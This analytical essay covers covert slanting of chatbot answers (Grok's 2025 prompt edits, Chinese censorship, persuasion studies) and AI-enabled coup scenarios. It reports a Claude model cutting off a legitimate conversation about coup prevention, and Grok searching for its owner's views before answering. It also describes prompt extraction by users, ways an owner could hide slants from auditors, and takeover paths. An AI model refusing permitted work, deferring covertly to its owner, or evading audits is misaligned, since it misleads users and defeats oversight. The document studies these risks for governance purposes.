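The chatbot's owner could get that reply in several ways. It could train the model on so many government press releases that the model repeats the figure they cite most. It could tell the people who rate answers during training to give higher marks to those that lead with the average. It could add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each user's question, telling it to give only national figures. It could filter out any answer that names a region. Or it could use people's language, location or account history to hide the regional figures only from patients in the four losing regions.

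These methods can all leave the model's abilities intact, although a model that never saw regional data could not calculate regional waits. Some are easier for outsiders to notice than others. An employee can edit a system prompt in minutes and restore it the same evening, but users can sometimes get the chatbot to print the prompt. Retraining takes longer and leaves no text for a user to read.

### What happened to Grok in 2025

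Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and it also replies to posts on his social network, X. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes Musk's deliberate efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers "woke" orthodoxy on race, gender and politics. In 2025, users also found three kinds of influence that xAI had not announced.

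In February, users who asked Grok to print its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied on X that a former OpenAI employee had added the line without approval, and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out. He said the company deliberately left the prompt readable. But xAI did not yet publish it, so users discovered the instruction only because they asked Grok for the prompt.

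On 14 May, Grok's account on X replied to dozens of posts about other subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*). It spread false information for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the account's system prompt. The company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. xAI did not name the person responsible or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, say what had happened to the staff involved. It began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised stricter review of edits and constant monitoring.

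Users caught the May change quickly because it affected Grok's answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like Grok's ordinary answers, and fewer people would have suspected an edit.

In July 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine. Of the 64 citations in its answer, 54 concerned Elon Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison then asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported. According to Willison's *Grok* (2025), the chatbot's visible reasoning showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the conflict before it answered "Israel".

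Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt, which instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and so searched for his opinions when asked for its own. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran ordinary searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

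On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said Grok had reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said in order to align itself with them. xAI published a new instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, the prompt had included a note that a fix to the underlying model was still in progress, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

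Somebody wrote the February and May instructions on purpose, but xAI says it approved neither, and outsiders have only its word that nobody senior wanted them. The July searches were probably an accident of training, since the prompt did not call for them and they did not happen every time. xAI plainly did approve other instructions in the published Grok 4 prompt, where it told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. People can disagree with those instructions, but they can also read them and decide how far to trust the answers.

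### What Chinese chatbots may say

In China, the state tells companies which answers to avoid. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must screen out illegal content and retrain models to prevent it. Any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before its public launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

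For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers missed the essential facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

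Pan and Xu found that refusal rates depended much less on the language of the question than on whether the model was Chinese or American, which suggests that training on censored Chinese text doesn't fully explain why Chinese models refuse more often. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, refused least. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, though ChatGLM's university origins could also explain it. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison, which covers models from 2023 and early 2025, can't prove the cause.

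*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how the same Chinese models respond to the same political activity in China and abroad. After adjusting for topic and other differences, it estimates that they refuse about 62 percentage points more often when the request concerns China. General caution about politics can't explain why a model would refuse to draft a petition about Beijing but agree to draft the same one about Paris. The study found only weak evidence that Chinese models as a group are more reluctant to help with political requests than American ones, and that result depended on which models it included.

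A state can also influence chatbots it doesn't regulate. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found media scripted or curated by the Chinese state in developers' training data. To test its effect, they further trained Llama 2, an open model, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, the retrained model's answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. After 64,000 items, the model described China as democratic, although the original had called it an autocracy.

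The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 88% of the time, and the figure for GPT-4o was 84%. The study doesn't show what caused the difference, and nothing in it suggests that Beijing tampered with either model. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but a follow-up by Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, on his site solomonmg found that newer ones reproduce phrases from state media considerably more often.

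### The US order on ideological bias

In July 2025, two weeks after the release of Grok 4, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications and test results.

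There is a good case for some rule of this kind. An official who uses a chatbot to summarise thousands of public comments needs to know whether it plays down one side. Governments set standards for most things they buy, and this order covers only government purchases. The Chinese Measures, by contrast, apply to services for the public and require registration in advance. The order's disclosure option would also make it harder to hide a chatbot's instructions.

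Somebody in government must decide what counts as neutral under the order. Its main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president opposes, and it gives no comparable example from his own side. Grok's February instruction would clearly violate the order if it appeared in a model sold to an agency, because it secretly protected two politically active men from criticism. But one of them was the president, so an official might be afraid to cancel a contract over it. The order may also affect the public, because a company may find it cheaper to change its model for all users than to maintain a separate version for the government.

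### How far answers move opinion

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of hidden instructions. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, and gave each a chatbot secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats on average cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect. However, the budget was imaginary, and they measured the change immediately after the conversation.

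A chatbot can shift people's views without making false statements or trying to persuade them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that people changed their budget preferences when a seemingly neutral chatbot framed the choice around a value such as fiscal conservatism. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions.

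Chatbots can have larger effects when someone tells them to persuade. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study of more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised agreement by about 13 points and elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points, although the debaters included four world champions and had paid preparation and cash prizes.

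AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with persuasion. A reliable oracle would not need to invent anything, because it could find 37 true claims that all favoured its owner's side.

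Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain such effects. The participants were paid to have these conversations, and most people don't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

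Small effects can still matter when one owner reaches millions of people. The philosopher Seth Lazar notes in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that slight influence over each voter can add up to a great deal of power over an evenly divided electorate. If ten million voters are evenly split and a chatbot's answers cause 50,000 of them (one in 200) to switch to the same side, that side wins by 100,000 votes. The experiments measured attitudes on a scale, so they can't show whether ordinary answers would change that many votes.

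Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a contest can use the best models, the companies that supply those models can still favor one side by deciding which positions the models will produce arguments for.

Warning people that a chatbot may be biased helps somewhat, but it can backfire. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT discussed economic claims with participants who disagreed with most academic economists about them. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned participants that it was biased towards the opposing party. A politician could therefore weaken an honest chatbot's influence by accusing it of bias.

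### What published instructions would catch

Publishing Grok's system prompt would have let anyone read the February instruction without having to question Grok. It would have exposed the May change only if the published text matched the prompt Grok was using, and an employee who evades the company's review is unlikely to post the new instruction on GitHub. An independent inspector could check at random times that the two match, or xAI's software could load only prompts that the company had already published.

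In July, Willison could read Grok's published prompt, see that nothing in it mentioned Musk, and look elsewhere for the cause. The fix was public too, so users could see when xAI edited it again. Willison records that xAI added the words "even when asked" to an instruction about searching for information on Grok itself. But readers can't detect slanted training data or biased ratings from a published prompt, and they would learn little about Chinese models from one if those models' refusals come from training or a separate filter.

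### Putting the same questions to several models

Outside auditors can detect a slant without knowing its source. Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer countries. According to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The Board ran its tests from Australia, where Chinese and Thai laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so the other models could presumably have answered too.

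A chatbot that refuses few requests overall can still refuse more often on politically sensitive topics. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), an audit repeated from July to September 2025, DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of requests in English, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But it refused most often on sensitive Chinese topics, such as political persecution. Auditors also have to interpret refusals carefully. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, but warns that its method sometimes counts a model as refusing when it says it doesn't know a politician.

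Auditors would probably have caught Grok's July searches, since Howard, Willison and TechCrunch all found them with a few questions. But the wording of the questions mattered, so auditors who asked only whom "one" should support could have missed them. The May change lasted only hours, and a brief test run every two weeks has about a 4% chance of coinciding with a change that lasts 12 hours.

Slanted answers are even harder to detect when only some users get them. If an owner slants answers for a random 1% of users, auditors with 300 ordinary-looking accounts have a 95% chance that at least one account is affected. If it slants answers only for undecided voters in one region, auditors whose accounts are all elsewhere will find nothing. An owner that recognises the auditors' accounts can also give those accounts honest answers.

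To find the omission in the hospital answer, an auditor would have to ask about each region separately, then check whether the general answer mentioned the four regions that would lose out.

### Competition among providers

If one chatbot gives a strange answer, users can ask another. Competition gave the people who noticed Grok's behaviour something to compare it with, and gave xAI a commercial reason to correct it. Competition also lets researchers make comparisons. xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, to correct Wikipedia's supposed bias. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles from the two. Many pairs were very similar, and Grokipedia's shift to the right relative to Wikipedia appeared mainly in the pairs that differed. Researchers can't compare chatbot conversations as easily because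 they are private.

Competition protects users much less when every provider has the same slant. China's 611 registered services all operate under the same Measures, and China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. Elsewhere, companies may train on overlapping data, which could give their models similar biases. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested six models on 12 topics and found no significant differences in how they changed users' beliefs. This is some reassurance that no owner was steering its model very differently from the others, but it also suggests that switching between the six would not have protected users from any bias the models shared.

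Customers may also prefer a slant they agree with. Competition would then produce a chatbot for each political camp, and few users would have reason to compare them. If one oracle had a much better record than the others, even careful users would tend to believe it when its rivals disagreed. Its owner could keep it accurate on other questions and use that trust to mislead them on a single one. In the hospital case, the answers would not conflict, since the national average and the regional figures are both correct. A rival that gave the regional figures would help the patient only if she thought to ask it as well.

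## A small group with sole access: the AI-enabled coup scenario

If a single group holds the only oracle good enough to help, other people can't check its answers against another oracle, and the group can use it against people who have nothing comparable to consult. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought examine the most extreme form of this danger, arguing that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take control of a country. Their argument covers AI that acts as well as AI that answers, so part of it doesn't apply to an oracle.

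### Why coups need other people

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, discusses two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their own power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with supporters. Established democracies have resisted military coups very well and executive coups less well. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became an authoritarian state.

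Both kinds need the cooperation of many people who can refuse it. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who asked them to help overturn it would probably fail. Officials want a justification they can believe in, which limits what a leader can openly demand. In Ghana, a military government eventually handed power back because so much of society had turned against how it governed.

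But the number of willing helpers can be small. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and so side with whoever they expect to win. If a tenth of an army backs a coup and the rest believe it has already succeeded, that tenth may be enough. A country's safety therefore depends less on how many people oppose a coup than on how confident they are that others will resist too.

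### What an oracle can and cannot supply

The Forethought report names three ways AI could weaken this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly serve one person. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or weapons design.

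Exclusive access to a reliable oracle is a danger even though the oracle can't do the work of soldiers or officials, such as guarding a building or processing an arrest warrant. Suppose a president has to leave office in two years, and only her staff may use the country's best oracle. They can ask how each judge on the constitutional court would rule on a bill to postpone the election, and redraft it until the forecast is favourable. The opposition first sees the bill on the day she publishes it and has to guess how the court will rule. A reliable oracle with no aims of its own has no secret loyalty, but its operator can get a similar effect by giving the public true but selective answers.

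Davidson thinks such an advantage matters because executive coups are usually long contests in which both sides suffer setbacks. But when Filan asked whether exclusive access would be enough without loyal machines, Davidson said this was "a lot less clear". He thinks the group's most obvious move would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the government and the army. An oracle would then bring back the danger it was supposed to remove, much as Bostrom's oracle could supply the source code for a genie. But someone would still have to build and install those systems, and other people could notice and object. A group might bypass the existing army by using the AI's answers to build new weapons, but Davidson says this depends on much more ambitious claims about superintelligence.

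One of his examples suggests that a plotter may not need advice. If a country hands its defence to machines that obey only the president, she can see for herself that they make a coup possible, and she needs no brilliant strategy. An oracle adds most when people are already willing to act but don't know what to do next.

Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as less important than a takeover by AI itself but more important than terrorist attacks with diseases designed by AI, though he said he hadn't compared them in depth. He argues that very few people want to kill everyone, while a great many want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI. That is a good reason to care who runs an oracle, but it isn't evidence that the people running it could take over a country with answers alone.

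### How Tegmark's confined AI takes over the world

Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* reprints the story that opens Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). The Omegas, a secret team inside a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus. They keep it off the internet, and its only output is messages and documents sent to a computer they control. The Omegas come to regard it as "the perfect oracle", though they also sell films it makes and run some of the software it writes, so it isn't purely an oracle. They won't sell its computer games or let it run robotic factories for fear that it would escape, so humans have to do much of the work their plan requires.

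| Stage | What the Omegas do | Who could have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Earn about $1 million a day on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, through thousands of accounts in invented names | Amazon, by checking who owned the accounts |
| Entertainment | Sell animated series through a company that claims to buy them from independent studios | Journalists who visited the studios, or employees who compared notes |
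| Technology | Give hired scientists Prometheus's research as if colleagues had written it, and patent inventions through proxies | Scientists who asked to meet those colleagues, patent offices, or the lawyers who hid the ownership |
| News | Run free channels for opposing political camps under apparently separate owners, and pay bribes | Rival networks that refused to sell, competition authorities, or an official who reported a bribe |
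| Elections | Groom candidates who win in one country after another | Election regulators who traced the support, or voters |
| World government | Remove the last dictators through coups and uprisings | The people who carried them out |

Bribery is a crime almost everywhere, and using invented names would probably count as fraud. The patents are doubtful too, because US law requires a human inventor and Prometheus conceived the inventions. The law fails in the story because each party sees only part of the plan. Amazon sees thousands of separate workers, a patent office sees unrelated firms, and viewers see competing news channels. Requiring companies to disclose their real owners might have done more to stop the Omegas than filtering their questions, most of which, such as how to make a better battery, would have looked harmless.

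Rivals fail because none comes close to matching Prometheus for years. The Omegas keep their improved computer hardware to themselves and use it only to upgrade the AI. After three months they are earning more than $100 million a day, but they don't begin their main effort to change people's political views until about two years after launch. With a lead of only three months, they would have built a very profitable entertainment company, but rivals would have caught up before the political effort began.

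It is harder to believe that nobody talks. Tegmark doesn't say how many people know what Prometheus is. If 20 people know, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that the secret survives four years is 0.98<sup>80</sup>, or about 20%. If 200 people know, it is about one in ten million. The Omegas need to keep the number small, and Prometheus's plans help because the screenwriters, data-centre staff and scientists never learn what their work is for.

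The Omegas mean well, and most voters in the story think their lives are getting better. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Tegmark later gives the story a more sinister turn, in which a small group that controls such an AI could take over the world, though the AI itself could be the same in both versions.

### Helpers, timing and questions without useful answers

The Omegas in Tegmark's story need money, staff and a good deal of luck, although the plot makes power look like a product of intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that people can cause severe harm by misusing even a system with little autonomy. But they insist that each step on a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence, because showing that one step is possible doesn't establish the whole path.

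One doubtful step is getting people to carry out the plan, since many will refuse if they know its purpose. The usual reply is that they needn't know, like the scientists who work for the Omegas. This is convincing for research and film-making, where the work looks the same whatever it is for, but much less convincing for the acts that overthrow a government. A soldier ordered to keep members of parliament out of their building can see what she is taking part in.

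Some questions also have no useful answer. If the outcome of a coup depends on what each soldier expects the others to do, a single rumour could decide it, and a truthful oracle might give only even odds. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics. A developer can test a program thousands of times during training, but nobody can rerun a political crisis to test a different plan. He was speaking in 2025, however, and early results on AI persuasion had already surprised him.

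Even an oracle that could only tell good plans from bad ones would help plotters. Suppose that, without an oracle, ten leaders would try to stay in power illegally and nine would fail. Those failures would alert the public and discourage imitators. If all ten first consulted an accurate oracle, the nine would give up and the tenth would go ahead. The same number of coups would succeed, but there would be no failed attempts to warn the public. Other leaders who now hold back for fear of prison might also act if they knew they would succeed.

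The other main disagreement is about timing. The advantage of better advice ends when opponents get equally good advice, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI with Mythos may have lasted less than three months. But the length of the lead matters less than whether the group can use it to gain lasting control of a court, an army or a parliament before rivals catch up. If the president's court approves her bill and the election date passes, the opposition will get an equally good oracle too late.

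### What commentators changed in their view after Mythos

When Anthropic restricted Mythos, people who worry about coups had a real case of exclusive access to consider. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post from about a month later, argues that the model makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because a smaller group with less expertise could now cause serious disruption. It treats access as a nearer danger than an AI seizing power itself, because a handful of companies decide who can use the most capable systems and who can defend themselves against them. The post welcomes Project Glasswing but shares the objection that one company chose whom to protect.

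The post outlines a six-step path to a coup and claims that Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible, from getting early access to causing disruption during a political crisis. The other three are a loss of trust and coordination in public institutions, a group with the connections to claim authority, and defenders who respond too slowly. If each step had an even chance of following the one before, the whole path would have about a 1.6% chance of success. If Mythos made the first three steps certain, that chance would rise eightfold to 12.5%, but seven in eight attempts would still fail for political reasons.

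A commenter who identifies as a hacker was less impressed by the model's capabilities, because people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems and a break-in rarely decides the outcome. The commenter worried more about one company having sole possession of the model, because the longer that lasts, the more reason others have to pressure or infiltrate the company. This could end in three ways, according to the comment: a political group gains control of the model, the company seeks power itself, or rivals get something equivalent. The third has partly happened with the general release of GPT-5.6, although a company that develops a much better model can start the process again.

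Another commenter expected the first AI-enabled takeovers in "rogue countries". The post's author agreed and suggested that the countries most at risk would have weak governments, poor civilian control of the army and heavy dependence on a few digital systems. These are informal opinions rather than research, but if they are right, the countries most at risk are also among the least likely to get early access to the best defensive tools.

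### Sharing access and approving questions jointly

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several independent bodies, so that people who want to stop a coup have equally good advice. Bengio's coalition would do something similar among countries. Within one country, parliament, the courts and the opposition parties could all have access. Sharing a model that finds software flaws is risky because each new user could carry out attacks. An oracle that gives political advice is safer to share, since the president's advantage depends on her opponents not having access to it.

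US policy has so far given earlier access to the executive branch but not to the bodies that are supposed to restrain it. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order of 2 June encourages developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. Early government access shortens the period in which a company has sole access, which helps against a company that wants power for itself, but it could make an executive coup easier. The framework behind the order is also confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president on 9 September to publish it.

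Joint approval would leave the oracle in one place but require several people to agree before anyone could ask it a sensitive question. The rule has to stop plotters without stopping ordinary work. Suppose each of five approvers independently rejects one legitimate question in ten. If all five must agree, only 59% of legitimate questions get through. If four must agree, 92% get through, and a plotter has to win over four people. If three must agree, 99% get through, but a plotter has to win over only three.

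These figures mean little if one person appoints all five approvers. A president who has filled the courts with loyalists would do the same to the panel. Fixed terms and appointments by rival parties would slow her down. The panel would also have to decide which questions are sensitive, and government lawyers may have good reasons to ask how the judges would rule on a bill. Approvers would need the query log to spot a plotter who splits that question into routine-looking parts. Neither California's nor the EU's AI safety law requires developers to set up such a panel.

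### Who checks a developer's own use

Developers can use their strongest models before anyone else, and limits on customers don't restrict a company while it has a model to itself. *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem* (Wong, 2026), written in April soon after the launch of Mythos, exaggerated in saying that in theory "nothing governs these companies other than their own morals and their investors". Some laws do apply, but lawmakers wrote them with other dangers in mind.

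California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from that use, and send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. But the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways. The model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escape human control. An oracle that advises its owner on how to take over a government does none of these, because it stays under human control and people commit the crimes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely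 follows California's approach.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act leaves a different gap by exempting general-purpose models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A plot to seize power would affect people's rights, so the exemption shouldn't cover it, but regulators would first have to discover the plot. The EU's voluntary code of practice addresses the problem more directly. It calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including manipulation of important decision-makers.

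In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. An auditor might discover executives plotting against the government, but the accord offers much less protection if a president is working with them.

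Embedded evaluators could see more than an auditor who visits occasionally. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. How useful the evaluators are against misuse depends on whether they may read the record of questions asked inside the company, including those from senior executives, because testing the models alone would not reveal misuse.

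An employee may be the first to notice the misuse. California's act protects staff who work on safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An engineer from another department who found a plot in the query log would have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report suspected lawbreaking. EU law protects people who report misuse only if it breaches the AI Act. Among the Omegas, the most likely informer would be a believer who changed her mind after the first bribe, and she would want to know she was legally protected before speaking.

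### Models that refuse to help

A refusal built into the model could work even if every employee stayed silent. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. But Anthropic could train another version without this rule, so outsiders would need to know which models the company uses internally.

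A model would also have trouble deciding what to refuse. Davidson thinks an army of robots that simply obeyed the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. An executive coup can advance through laws properly passed by a loyal parliament, so a rule against unlawful seizures of power would allow those steps. Forbidding illegitimate seizures would catch more of them, but the model would have to make political judgements, which people had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

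Broad refusals can also hinder people trying to prevent a coup. One commenter on the post about Mythos reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had cut off a conversation about that post. The president's opposition would need to ask almost the same question as her staff, because it can't prepare a challenge to her bill without knowing how the judges are likely to rule.
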